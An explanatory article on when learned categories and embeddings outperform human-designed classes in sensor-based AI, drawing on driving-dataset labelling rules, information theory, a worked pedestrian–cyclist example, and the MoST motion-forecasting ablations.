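# Why learned categories can beat human-designed ones in sensor-based AI

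## What human-designed and learned categories are

Many AI systems work from sensors, such as cameras, microphones, X-ray machines, watches that record movement, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Raw readings are too many and too detailed to act on directly, so a system first turns them into a shorter description. Human-designed categories are classes, grades or attributes that people list in advance, such as "pedestrian", a phoneme (one of the basic sounds of a language) or a grade of arthritis, and the system sorts its readings into them. Learned categories form during training, as a model adjusts how it divides or describes the data until it does well at a task, without anyone deciding beforehand where the divisions fall.

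Systems that use learned categories sometimes predict or act better than those that use human-designed ones, and sometimes worse. Learned categories also tend to lack names, which can make a system's decisions harder to check or dispute.

### From laser pulses to a named box

Suppose a person wheels a bicycle across a road in front of a self-driving car. In recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo has published for researchers, the car's main lidar produces a grid of 64 rows and 2,650 columns ten times a second, covering the full circle around the car, according to *CrossLiDAR* (2026). Each of the roughly 170,000 cells can hold a distance and the strength of the returning pulse. Cameras add far more data. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cars behind nuScenes, another public driving dataset, carried six cameras, each producing twelve images a second.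 Each image measures 1,600 by 900 pixels after cropping. Very little of this data concerns the person, since all the pedestrians, vehicles and other foreground objects in nuScenes together account for less than 7% of its lidar points.

Human annotators then draw boxes around objects in the recordings. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced the Waymo data, defines a box by seven numbers: three coordinates for its centre, its length, width and height, and the angle it faces. Each box also has a class name and a tracking ID, which stays the same for an object across frames. The ID lets anyone calculate an object's speed by dividing the distance its box has moved by the time that has passed. *nuScenes* (2020) reports that moving pedestrians in its dataset average 1.3 metres a second and moving bicycles 4. The dataset has two labelled frames a second,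 so at those speeds a pedestrian's box moves 65 centimetres between frames and a bicycle's moves two metres. A detector, the part of the system that finds objects, trains on these boxes until it can produce similar ones from new readings.

The class an object is given depends on written labelling rules. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces Waymo's rules for camera images. Under these rules, someone riding a bicycle is a cyclist, but someone pushing one is a pedestrian, and the label leaves out the bicycle. Someone on a kick scooter is also a pedestrian, but the label includes the scooter. Waymo uses four classes for its lidar boxes (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign), and a bicycle that nobody is riding has no obvious place among them. For someone pushing a bicycle, a planner (the part that chooses the car's path) working from these boxes alone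 would receive only the class "pedestrian" and the person's size, position and walking speed. It would receive nothing about the bicycle, which the person could mount a second later.

The same readings can also yield an embedding, a list of numbers whose format is learned in training. Waymo's current cars use both kinds of description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs "objects, semantics, and rich embeddings" for later parts of the system. An embedding of the person in the road might contain a few hundred numbers. No single number has to stand for "pedestrian" or "bicycle", but together they can preserve the bicycle, the person's lean and the turn of the head if those details helped with the training task. Details that did not help may be lost, as the bicycle was from the box.

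### Why people draw the lines where they do

Categories are useful for more than prediction. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) collects thirteen operations that concepts support in people, animals and machines. These include sorting new instances, communication (the word "zebra" evokes the same idea in speaker and listener), learning from examples such as picture books, and inference (this animal is a zebra, so it eats plants). Human-designed categories in sensor systems have similar uses. They help an engineer tell a regulator what a car detected, two annotators agree about a picture, and a radiologist show a trainee what a grade looks like. They also give a doctor a definite point at which to act differently.

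Human-designed categories tend to have boundaries that are easy to state, but simple rules leave some cases unclear. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, give the example of pedestrians and riders. A natural rule makes anyone walking or standing a pedestrian and anyone on a bicycle a rider, but someone sitting on a bicycle at a red light is ambiguous. Annotation guides commonly count anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, which doesn't help when the feet are hidden in the photograph. Another rule could cover hidden feet, but Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite list of rules will cover every case, and that a longer guide causes its own errors because annotators cannot remember it.

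They also measured how such doubt affects a detector. For each labelled person in a European dataset, they estimated how much annotators would disagree about whether the thing in the picture was a human being, then removed the most disputed cases from the training data. The resulting pedestrian detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, most noticeably those who were partly hidden, because such people had made up many of the disputed cases.

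Different teams define categories differently. Waymo's rules give separate boxes to a person pushing a stroller and the child inside it, while *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, instructs annotators to put the person and stroller in one box. The published definitions for *Mixed Signals* count an electric bike as a bicycle, but its instructions to annotators group it with motorcycles. nuScenes has labels for 23 classes, but its detection task merges similar ones and drops any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, leaving ten.

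All of this is reasonable if the aim is a shared vocabulary, but predicting an outcome from sensor data is a different aim. A foot on the ground is easy to explain to an annotator. It may also be a decent clue to where someone will be in three seconds, since people tend to name differences that matter to them, but whether it is the best clue has to be tested.

Embeddings have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In Shani's comparison of ten mathematical languages for concepts, vector spaces (the geometry behind embeddings) directly support similarity and discrimination, but a designer has to add support for communication and inference.

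### Three forms and two places

A learned scheme can still be a set of categories. Training can group similar readings into clusters or give each reading a code from a fixed inventory, so that the person with the bicycle might become number 317 of 500. This resembles a human list, except that the boundaries come from the data and the categories have no names. A continuous score is a single number, such as the estimated probability that the person will be in the car's lane three seconds from now. It has no boundaries until somebody picks a threshold. An embedding consists of many numbers, so it can place the person close to cyclists in some respects and close to pedestrians in others.

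Learned clusters and codes can differ from human-designed categories both in granularity, meaning how many categories there are, and in where the boundaries run. Human-designed sets also vary in granularity, as with Waymo's four classes for boxes and 28 for labelling the pixels of video. If 500 learned codes outperform four named classes, the reason may be the learned boundaries or just the larger number of categories. In the second case, 500 human-designed categories might have done just as well.

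Any of the three forms can replace human categories in either of two places. One is the intermediate representation, the description that one part of a system passes to the next. Rudzicz, in *Principles of Representation Learning*, a university lecture, writes the arrangement as

x → z → ŷ

where an encoder turns the reading x into a representation z, and a small "head" turns z into a prediction ŷ. Named boxes are one choice of z, and an embedding is another. The other place is the training target, the quantity against which training compares ŷ. An X-ray model can train to reproduce a radiologist's grade, or it can train to predict what later happened to the patient.

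A system can learn its own representation of the data and still use human-designed categories. In one lecture demonstration, a small neural network trained on 5,000 photographs from ten named classes learned to reduce each photograph's 3,072 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier then identified 55% of new photographs correctly from those numbers, compared with 28% from the raw pixels. Because people had named the classes used for both training and testing, the result shows that the learned representation was better than raw pixels for reproducing human categories, but not whether those categories were worth reproducing.

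Learning from data does not guarantee an improvement either. Rudzicz also compressed small images of handwritten digits from 64 pixel values to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and ignores the task, and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.2%. What a representation keeps depends on the objective. Training on labels pulls together examples that share a label, while training a network to reconstruct its input preserves information in general, including much that a given task does not need.

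### What it means for one scheme to beat another

A learned scheme beats a human-designed one when it gives better results on a downstream task, judged by a measure that comes from neither scheme. The downstream task is the final prediction or action that the scheme is for. Examples of such measures are whether a person stepped into the lane and whether a patient later needed surgery.

Agreement with human labels cannot show which kind of category is better, because the human labels get a perfect score by definition. The main score of the nuScenes benchmark, for example, combines success at finding the labelled objects with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, all measured against the annotators' work. In 2020 the organisers added a measure closer to driving, Planning KL-Divergence, which compares the plan a planner makes from a detector's output with the plan it makes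 from the human-labelled boxes. The best possible score is zero, which means the plans do not differ. If extra information about the bicycle led the planner to leave more room, the score would be worse, however sensible the manoeuvre.

Such benchmarks remain useful for comparing detectors. Fong and colleagues cite evidence that the main nuScenes score tracks planning performance better than an older measure of detection accuracy does. But the benchmarks can't reward a detector for being more accurate than the human labels. According to *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, Waymo's labels often violate Waymo's own rules, so a detector could lose marks for following those rules.

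The outcome used to compare categories can be more or less independent of them. A person's position three seconds later is a much fairer test than a class name, but annotators still have some influence on it if researchers take that position from the centre of a hand-drawn box. The outcome doesn't have to be entirely free of human categories. Researchers can use written words to compare phonemes with learned sound codes, even though words are a human convention, because neither scheme defines which words the speaker said.

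The test data should also come from somewhere new. Rudzicz describes an imaginary plot of patient records that form clear clusters. The clusters are labelled by disease, but they really follow the hospital that treated each patient. A model built on them could do well on more patients from the same hospitals and fail badly elsewhere. A pattern like this, which predicts the target for an irrelevant reason, is called a shortcut. If a learned scheme wins by using a shortcut, the result is little evidence that its categories are better.

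### From hand-built features to learned ones

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known account of how learning displaced human design. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants using hidden Markov models, which are statistical models, beat those that used less computation and relied more on built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later reduced the built-in knowledge further. In vision, researchers first searched images for edges or simple solid shapes, then used SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive patches. They later replaced all of these with neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term but eventually holds back progress, and he lists "objects" among the ideas that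 designers should not build in.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later with *A Better Lesson* (2019). Convolution, the main operation in the image networks that Sutton praised, is a human design. It means a network doesn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and they use labels to specify what the system should learn. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand" because the human work has moved somewhere else. He also thinks that some knowledge is missing because nobody built it in. One driving network read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake that people avoid because they know stop signs are red.

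Both essays rely on chosen examples, and neither compares two schemes under controlled conditions. They also partly concern different parts of a system. Sutton's speech and vision cases mostly concern the intermediate representation, where learned features did replace edges and SIFT. Brooks's point about labels concerns the training target, where the human names often stayed. A network can learn all its features and still be trained entirely to match human labels such as "pedestrian". One can therefore accept Sutton's history without knowing whether those labels are good training targets.

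### What interpretability requires

Researchers use "interpretability" in several senses. For comparing categories, what matters is whether a person can say what a category picks out, check whether a given case belongs, and dispute the answer. The foot-on-the-ground rule meets this standard because anyone can state it, look at the foot, and object that the person was plainly riding. Nobody can do that with the 131st number in an embedding, at least without a good deal of further work. A score falls in between. Anyone with the records can check whether people given a 20% probability of entering the lane did so about a fifth of the time, but it is hard to dispute a single case from the number alone.

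A named category is not always interpretable, for example when the foot is out of sight, or when annotators used a different definition from the published one, as with the electric bikes in *Mixed Signals*. People can also name a learned category later. Someone might look through cluster 317, find that it consists almost entirely of people pushing bicycles, write a rule for it and add it to the human list.

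## What theory says about sorting sensor data into fixed categories

When a car reduces a person pushing a bicycle to the class "pedestrian", no later part of the system can recover the bicycle from the class name. Information theory has a general form of this point, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the sensor reading, Y the outcome of interest, such as whether the person enters the car's lane, and C the category that the system computes from X. Then

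I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles the toss of a fair coin. Sorting a reading into a category can preserve what the reading reveals about the outcome or lose some of it, but it cannot add anything.

The inequality holds only if the category C depends on nothing but the sensor reading X. An annotator who has watched the rest of a recording can label a frame using information the frame doesn't contain, and a radiologist who has read the patient's notes can do the same with a scan. Such labels can improve a model during training, but once in use the model has only the reading, so the limit applies.

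The limit applies to embeddings too, because they are also computed from the reading. A badly trained embedding may carry no information about the outcome. The inequality therefore proves that categories can lose information, but it gives no reason to expect a learned scheme to keep it. A learned description is guaranteed to carry at least as much information as the category only if the category can be worked out from it. A system that passes on both boxes and embeddings, as Waymo's does, meets that condition.

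### From information to decisions

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they allow. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, dates Blackwell's result to 1951. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain it through "garbling". A source is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other by merging some of its signals or scrambling them at random. Anyone with the original source can imitate the garbled one, so they never need to do worse, whatever the decision or payoffs. Blackwell also proved the converse, which is much harder. If one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

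A category is a garbling of the sensor reading, meaning that it is derived from the reading and adds no information, so an ideal decision maker never does worse with the reading than with the category. Often neither of two sets of categories is a garbling of the other, and then which set is better depends on the task. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of information sources unranked because neither source is a garbling of the other.

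A source can carry more bits of information about the world and still be less useful for making decisions. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three possible states of the world and two sources. From the probabilities they give, the first source carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the second about 0.31, but the best decisions yield an average reward of 0.375 with the first and 0.5 with the second. Much of the first source's extra information concerns a state in which no action brings any reward. An embedding could similarly contain plenty of detail about the scene but little about what the car should do.

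### A worked example

A small invented case shows how much the choice of boundaries can matter. Suppose a sensor gives four equally likely readings, and each has a known probability that the person will enter the lane:

| Reading | Probability of entering the lane |
|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian facing away from the road | 0.1 |
| 2. Pedestrian facing the road | 0.6 |
| 3. Cyclist facing away from the road | 0.4 |
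| 4. Cyclist facing the road | 0.9 |

The human-designed scheme groups readings 1 and 2 as "pedestrian" and 3 and 4 as "cyclist". Pedestrians enter the lane 35% of the time on average and cyclists 65%. With these categories, the best rule is to predict that cyclists enter and pedestrians do not, which is right 65% of the time. A learned scheme, also with two groups, puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, which sorts people by the direction they face. Its groups enter the lane 25% and 75% of the time, so the best rule for them is right 75% of the time.

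| Scheme | Accuracy | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed: {1,2} and {3,4} | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| Learned: {1,3} and {2,4} | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| All four readings kept apart | 75% | 0.28 bits |

Both schemes have two categories, so the learned one's ten-percentage-point gain comes entirely from better boundaries. Here Blackwell's theorem does rank the two. If someone flipped the learned label at random one time in five, the resulting groups would enter the lane 35% and 65% of the time, the same rates as the human-designed groups. The human-designed scheme is therefore a garbling of the learned one for this outcome. A decision maker who knows the probabilities can never expect to do better with the human-designed scheme when the decision depends only on whether the person will enter.

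Keeping all four readings apart adds information but no accuracy, because the best guess for each reading stays the same. The extra information helps when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose failing to brake for someone who enters has a loss of 4, and braking for nothing has a loss of 1. The car should then brake whenever the probability of entry exceeds 0.2. Under either two-group scheme it has to brake every time, for an average loss of 0.5. With four separate readings it can keep driving when the pedestrian is facing away, which lowers the average loss to 0.375.

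### When the human-designed scheme wins

The example so far assumes that we know the four probabilities. A learner has to estimate them from labelled cases, and this can reverse the result. With no labelled cases, the human rule that cyclists enter and pedestrians do not is right 65% of the time, while a learner can only guess and is right 50% of the time.

A learner that has seen one labelled case of each reading can predict that the same thing will happen again. This prediction is right 82% of the time for readings 1 and 4 (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the time for readings 2 and 3. The average is 67%, just above the human rule's accuracy. With three cases of each reading, the average rises to 70%.

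The human scheme does better early on because its rule includes knowledge of which group tends to enter, not because of the grouping. A learner that had to work this out for pedestrians and cyclists from the same four labels would average only 54.5%.

Four labels are enough here because there are only four readings. A patch of nine grey pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10²¹ possible readings. Suppose a sensor had a million equally likely readings, split equally among the four kinds in the table, and a learner treated each reading as unrelated to the others. The learner would need labels for about 880,000 readings to match a human-designed rule that uses no labels. Neural networks need far fewer because they apply what they learn from one reading to similar ones. How many fewer depends on whether readings the network treats as similar also have similar outcomes.

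Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse the effect of limited data mathematically. In their model each class is a cloud of points around a centre, in a space of d dimensions. A classifier estimates the two centres from N labelled examples per class and assigns each new point to the nearer one. With S for how well separated the classes are, the error rate is approximately

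Q( √S / √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The terms with d in them come from errors in estimating the centres. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for any finite N, the approximate error falls if one first reduces the number of dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes. Taking S = 4 and ten examples per class, the formula gives an error of about 30% with 1,000 dimensions and 10% with 100. With 1,000 examples per class the figures are 3.0% and 2.3%, and with unlimited data there is no difference.

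Discarding detail can therefore improve predictions even though it can't add information, but the benefit shrinks as data accumulate. This helps explain why a short list of human-designed categories might do well on a small dataset. It equally supports learned compression, since Turgeman and Tirer also show that a system can find the right direction from unlabelled data.

Limited computing power has a similar effect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the set V of predictors that an observer can use:

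I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The first term is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and the second is the lowest with X. The paper's example is an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the plain text, in Shannon's sense, but a reader who cannot break the code can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message raises the usable information from about zero. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase in ordinary mutual information. A detector may similarly raise the usable information for a simple planner that can use a few named boxes but not 170,000 lidar cells. An embedding can do the same if the planner can use its format.

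Categories of objects may also be useful to any observer with limited computing power, whether people define the categories or the observer learns them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would not need larger units. A limited observer does better by learning what kinds of objects emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave. A learner might therefore discover by itself something like the "objects" that Sutton did not want designers to build in, though not necessarily the ones people would have named.

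### The sample-size argument for named parts

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), writing at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance systems, make a more specific case for human-designed categories in self-driving cars. Their argument, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, concerns testing as well as training. If a system fails once in a billion situations, a tester has to go through roughly a billion to see it fail. The two researchers see no way to avoid this for a network that maps sensor data straight to steering and braking.

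A system made of named parts allows a shortcut, because a crash may require several things to go wrong together. Another vehicle must be in a dangerous position, for example, and both the camera detector and the radar detector must miss it. If there are T such events with probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × p₁ × … × p_T

where c limits how much likelier each event becomes once the earlier ones have happened. A value of 1 would cover full independence. For three events with a probability of one in a million each, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the lemma that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use, about 16 million examples without a failure would be enough to establish the one-in-a-million figures with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take around 10¹⁸.

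The strength of the bound depends heavily on c. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a car in a dangerous position is, if anything, easier to detect than most, because it is close and because rare types of vehicle are more often at the roadside than straight ahead. But some conditions could impair several parts at once. If c were 1,000, the bound for the same three events would be a billion times weaker, at one in a billion.

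The argument also sets aside failures that happen even when every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes, and assume that the probability of such cases is close enough to zero. The person who mounts the bicycle they were pushing is another such case, because "pedestrian" was the correct class. The sample-size argument is therefore strong if the categories already capture everything that matters, but a supporter of learned schemes would dispute that they do.

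More recent theory supports part of the argument. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers models that reach an answer through a chain of T steps. If the training data includes every step, the number of examples a model needs does not depend on T. If the data includes only the final answer, that number can grow in proportion to T, although for some models it grows no faster than log T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that, for some simple models, learning from final answers alone is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even when learning each step is easy. Both results assume that the steps shown in training lead to the answer, so named categories offer the same advantage only if the outcome depends on the sensor data through those categories.

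### Six reasons a learned scheme can win

A learned scheme may beat a human-designed one for at least six reasons, which call for different remedies. Several of these remedies would let people keep named categories.

| Reason | Problem with the human-designed scheme | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | It groups cases that have different outcomes | The learned scheme still wins with the same number of categories |
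| Granularity | It has too few categories | The gap closes when both schemes have the same number |
| Missing attributes | It omits a detail that matters, such as the bicycle | The gap closes when people add that attribute to the labels |
| Hard assignment | It gives one label whether the detector is 51% or 99% sure | The gap closes when the system passes on a probability for every class |
| Label noise | Annotators label similar cases differently | The gap closes when several annotators label each case and settle disagreements |
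| Stages trained apart | The detector trains without regard to which errors harm the planner | The gap closes when the final error also trains the detector, with the same named classes in between |

In the worked example, redrawing the two groups raised the information from 0.07 to 0.19 bits, but splitting each human-designed group in two would have raised it to 0.28 without moving any existing boundary. Only a comparison with equal numbers of categories isolates the effect of where the boundaries are, which is the purpose of the five-bin test in the knee X-ray research. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) also gives the maximum information a set of categories can carry as the logarithm of their number, so Waymo's four class names can carry at most two bits per object, while 500 learned codes could carry almost nine.

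Adding an attribute also increases the number of categories. For example, recording which way people face would split the two human-designed groups into all four readings. To show that the attribute itself matters, an experiment would have to compare it with another way of splitting the same classes into the same number of parts. An open-set ablation in driving research examines the extreme case of objects that fit none of the classes.

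Labeling errors reduce accuracy even when the boundaries between categories are good. In the worked example, randomly mislabeling one case in ten would lower the human-designed scheme's accuracy from 65% to 62%. Correcting those labels would recover the three points, but the scheme would still be ten points less accurate than the learned one.

Hard assignment and separate training are common in existing driving systems. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on predicting how road users will move. It reports that most methods and benchmarks assume perfect input from the detector, but real detectors make errors that carry through to the planner. It also warns that a poorly designed interface between two parts can lose information, and that a better prediction module does not necessarily improve the whole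 system.

These last two problems are often hard to distinguish from the effect of the interface, because researchers who replace boxes with embeddings tend to switch to joint training of the whole system at the same time. To isolate each effect, they would need to test both boxes and embeddings, each with separate and joint training. If boxes gain as much from joint training as embeddings do, that gain doesn't come from the learned format. The same caution applies when the learned system has a larger network or more training data.

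### The best categories for a given purpose

If a system can afford only a short description, which details should it keep? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, answer this by requiring the designer to say first what the description is for. Their example is speech. Someone who wants a transcript needs the features that distinguish words, and someone who wants to identify the speaker needs different ones. Given a reading X and a relevant outcome Y, the method looks for the compressed description T that minimises

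I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much detail T keeps about the reading, and it counts as a penalty. The second measures how much information T gives about the outcome, weighted by β. At β = 0, all readings go into a single category. As β grows, the categories become finer, until readings with different implications for the outcome are all in separate categories.

The solution assigns a reading to a category according to how closely their outcome probabilities match, so two readings that look completely different can share a category. In the worked example, the pedestrian and the cyclist who face away are grouped together because they are the two least likely to enter the lane. Of the seven ways to split the four readings into two groups, this one keeps the most information about the outcome.

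This definition of good categories is hard to improve on, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The method assumes the joint probabilities of readings and outcomes are known. Tishby and colleagues don't address how to estimate them from a sample, which is where the human rule had its advantage.

### Colour names as efficient compression

The best evidence that human categories can be close to optimal comes from colour words. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with similar data for English. It models a speaker who has a colour in mind and picks a word, and a listener who infers the colour from the word. A vocabulary is complex if its words preserve a lot of detail about what the speaker had in mind, and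 accurate if the listener's idea of the colour is close to the speaker's. The information bottleneck gives the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

The languages came close to that limit. Their average shortfall was 0.18 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that based complexity on the number of colour terms. To test whether almost any sensible vocabulary would have scored well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the colour wheel. Of the real languages, 93% scored better than all their variants, and the rest scored better than most of theirs.

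The fit isn't perfect. The model wrongly predicts that languages with few colour words should have a prominent word for yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues also had to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. They used the naming data for this, but checked the results on languages left out of the estimate. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that such models usually assume an ideal listener and error-free transmission, which is not always realistic.

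Other work helps explain where the efficiency comes from. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, but only when they had to use separate symbols, as people use words. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier got efficient, human-like vocabularies from networks that both communicated and passed their language on to new learners. Neither process alone produced them as clearly. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's review, *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), likewise treats ease of learning and efficient communication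 as the two main explanations for features that word meanings share across languages.

Neither pressure has much to do with predicting what a sensor's target will do next. Colour words are near-optimal for letting a listener know which colour a speaker has in mind. The best boundaries for judging from a photograph whether a wound is infected are different, and might run through the middle of "red". The balance between detail and brevity would also change, because people have to learn and remember their vocabulary, whereas two parts of a computer system can exchange hundreds of numbers many times a second. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated an average β of 1.03 for human languages, barely above the value of 1 at which a single word for all colours would be best.

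Human-designed categories may still predict well. Colour words developed over generations of use, and a committee may have drawn up an arthritis scale or a list of road users with outcomes in mind. A learned scheme is also, at best, optimal only for the outcome it was trained on. Suppose the car in the worked example needed to predict whether the person would soon be moving faster than a run, and the probabilities for the four readings were 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Sorting people into pedestrians and cyclists would give the right answer 90% of the time, while sorting them by the way they face would do no better than chance.

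## Driving and robotics benchmarks

A list of named classes fails most plainly when something on the road belongs to none of them. In *MoST*, Mu, Ji and colleagues at Waymo (2024) measured how much such things matter when a model forecasts where road users will go. They gave the model learned descriptions of the whole scene in addition to the usual bounding boxes, then removed parts of those descriptions to find out which had helped. Few headline scores from newer designs separate the causes of an improvement as well as these experiments do.

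### How MoST built its tokens

MoST used one second of recordings from eight cameras and a lidar to forecast the next eight seconds. It represented the scene as tokens, which are the units in the sequence that a neural network processes. Each token was an embedding of one piece of the scene. MoST built the tokens in five steps.

1. An image network that had already trained on a large collection of pictures turned each camera image into a grid of feature vectors. With SAM, the network that worked best, the grid was 64 by 64 and each vector had 256 numbers.
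2. The system calculated where each lidar point would appear in the camera images, and attached the feature vector from that place to the point.
3. It sorted the points into three groups. Ground points went into tiles of 10 by 10 metres. Points inside a detector's boxes became "agents", such as vehicles and pedestrians. The system split whatever was left into connected clumps, which Mu and colleagues call open-set objects.
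4. For each tile, agent or clump, it pooled the image features of all the points and added a description of their shape and of the box around them. It then combined this information across the frames, which left one embedding per element.
5. Up to 768 of these embeddings went into the prediction network, along with the usual named inputs: tracked boxes, a road map and the state of the traffic lights.

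A person pushing a bicycle would have counted as an agent. The bicycle's points would have fallen inside the person's box or formed a separate open-set object next to it, so the predictor could have received some information about the bicycle either way. Human-designed categories still played a large role, because the detector's classes determined which points counted as agents.

### The comparison with Wayformer

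The baseline was Wayformer, an existing prediction network that received the named inputs but no sensor features. Both models predicted six possible paths for each road user.

The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, is the average distance between a predicted path and the true one, taken for whichever of the six paths came closest:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₖ(t) − p(t)‖

Here p̂ₖ(t) is the position on path k at time t, p(t) is the true position, and T is the number of time steps. The result is in metres, and lower is better. It does not depend on the model's confidence in each path.

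Soft mAP (soft mean average precision) takes confidence into account. The benchmark ranks forecasts by confidence and counts one as correct if it ends close enough to the road user's true position. It then calculates what share of forecasts are correct as it includes less confident ones, and averages the result over types of manoeuvre, such as left turns. "Soft" means that a second correct path for the same road user doesn't count as an error. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

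| Model, with one decoder | minADE | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.5830 | 0.4110 |
| MoST, 6 internal paths | 0.5228 | 0.4207 |
| MoST, 64 internal paths | 0.5487 | 0.4380 |

MoST's best results are a 10.3% lower error and a 6.6% higher soft mAP, but they come from two different versions of the model. Reducing the number of internal paths from 64 to 6 lowered the error by 2.6 centimetres with the same kind of tokens, so some of the gain may have little to do with how the model represented the scene. Wayformer also improved without any sensor features when Mu and colleagues combined three decoders, the parts of the network that produce the paths. Its minADE fell to 0.5494, almost the same as that of the 64-path MoST, although its soft mAP rose only to 0.4239.

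The tokens helped more in difficult situations. Mu and colleagues collected the 4,024 scenarios that were hardest for one model or the other. On these, soft mAP rose by 12.4%, from 0.2382 to 0.2677, but the error fell by only 3%. In one recording, a vehicle entered a plaza that the road map didn't cover. MoST predicted that the vehicle might follow an arrow painted on the ground and turn right, and Wayformer did not predict this.

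### Which tokens helped

To save computing time, Mu and colleagues ran their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) on a version of MoST that used sensor features from a single frame.

| Version | minADE | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, no tokens | 0.5830 | 0.4110 |
| MoST, all three groups | 0.5483 | 0.4321 |
| Without agent tokens | 0.5520 | 0.4273 |
| Without ground tokens | 0.5514 | 0.4241 |
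| Without open-set tokens | 0.5654 | 0.4112 |

Removing the open-set objects eliminated almost all of the gain in soft mAP and about half the gain in minADE. Removing the agent tokens made much less difference. Mu and colleagues had argued for using sensor features partly because an embedding of a pedestrian can in principle record posture and gaze, but in this test such details added little to the bounding box. As explanations, they suggest that a box is enough to characterise most road users' movement and that a scene contains few agents. An average over all road users could also hide a large benefit in rare cases, such as a person about to mount a bicycle.

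So the main weakness of the named scheme here was coverage. Other ablations support this. With lidar features but no camera features, MoST had a minADE of 0.5486, almost identical to that of the full single-frame version, and achieved about half of that version's gain in soft mAP. Much of the benefit therefore came from the position and shape of things, without any learned knowledge of what they looked like.

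Grouping the points into objects made little difference to the score. Mu and colleagues also tried tokens taken from a plain grid over each image, regardless of object boundaries. These reached a soft mAP of 0.4261, compared with 0.4265 for object-based tokens carrying camera features alone.

### Deleting boxes and roads

To imitate missed detections and a faulty map, Mu and colleagues deleted some of the named inputs at random.

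| Share deleted | Soft mAP, boxes deleted | Soft mAP, road map deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4396 | 0.4396 |
| 10% | 0.4302 | 0.4217 |
| 30% | 0.4235 | 0.4010 |
| 50% | 0.4164 | 0.3499 |

Even with half the boxes missing, MoST scored slightly above the 0.4121 reported for Wayformer. Missing map data hurt its performance far more. The MoST paper describes the result with 30% of the map missing as on par with a baseline that has the full map, but MoST's score of 0.4010 is a little below Wayformer's. With half the map missing, MoST's prediction error (minADE) rose from 0.5515 to 0.6707.

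The learned tokens could not replace the road map, which is as much a human design as a list of classes. One likely reason is that the map includes road the sensors cannot yet detect. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 110 metres in eight seconds, while the lidar in this dataset reaches 75 metres. The published results don't include Wayformer at each level of damage, so it is hard to say how much of MoST's resilience came from the tokens.

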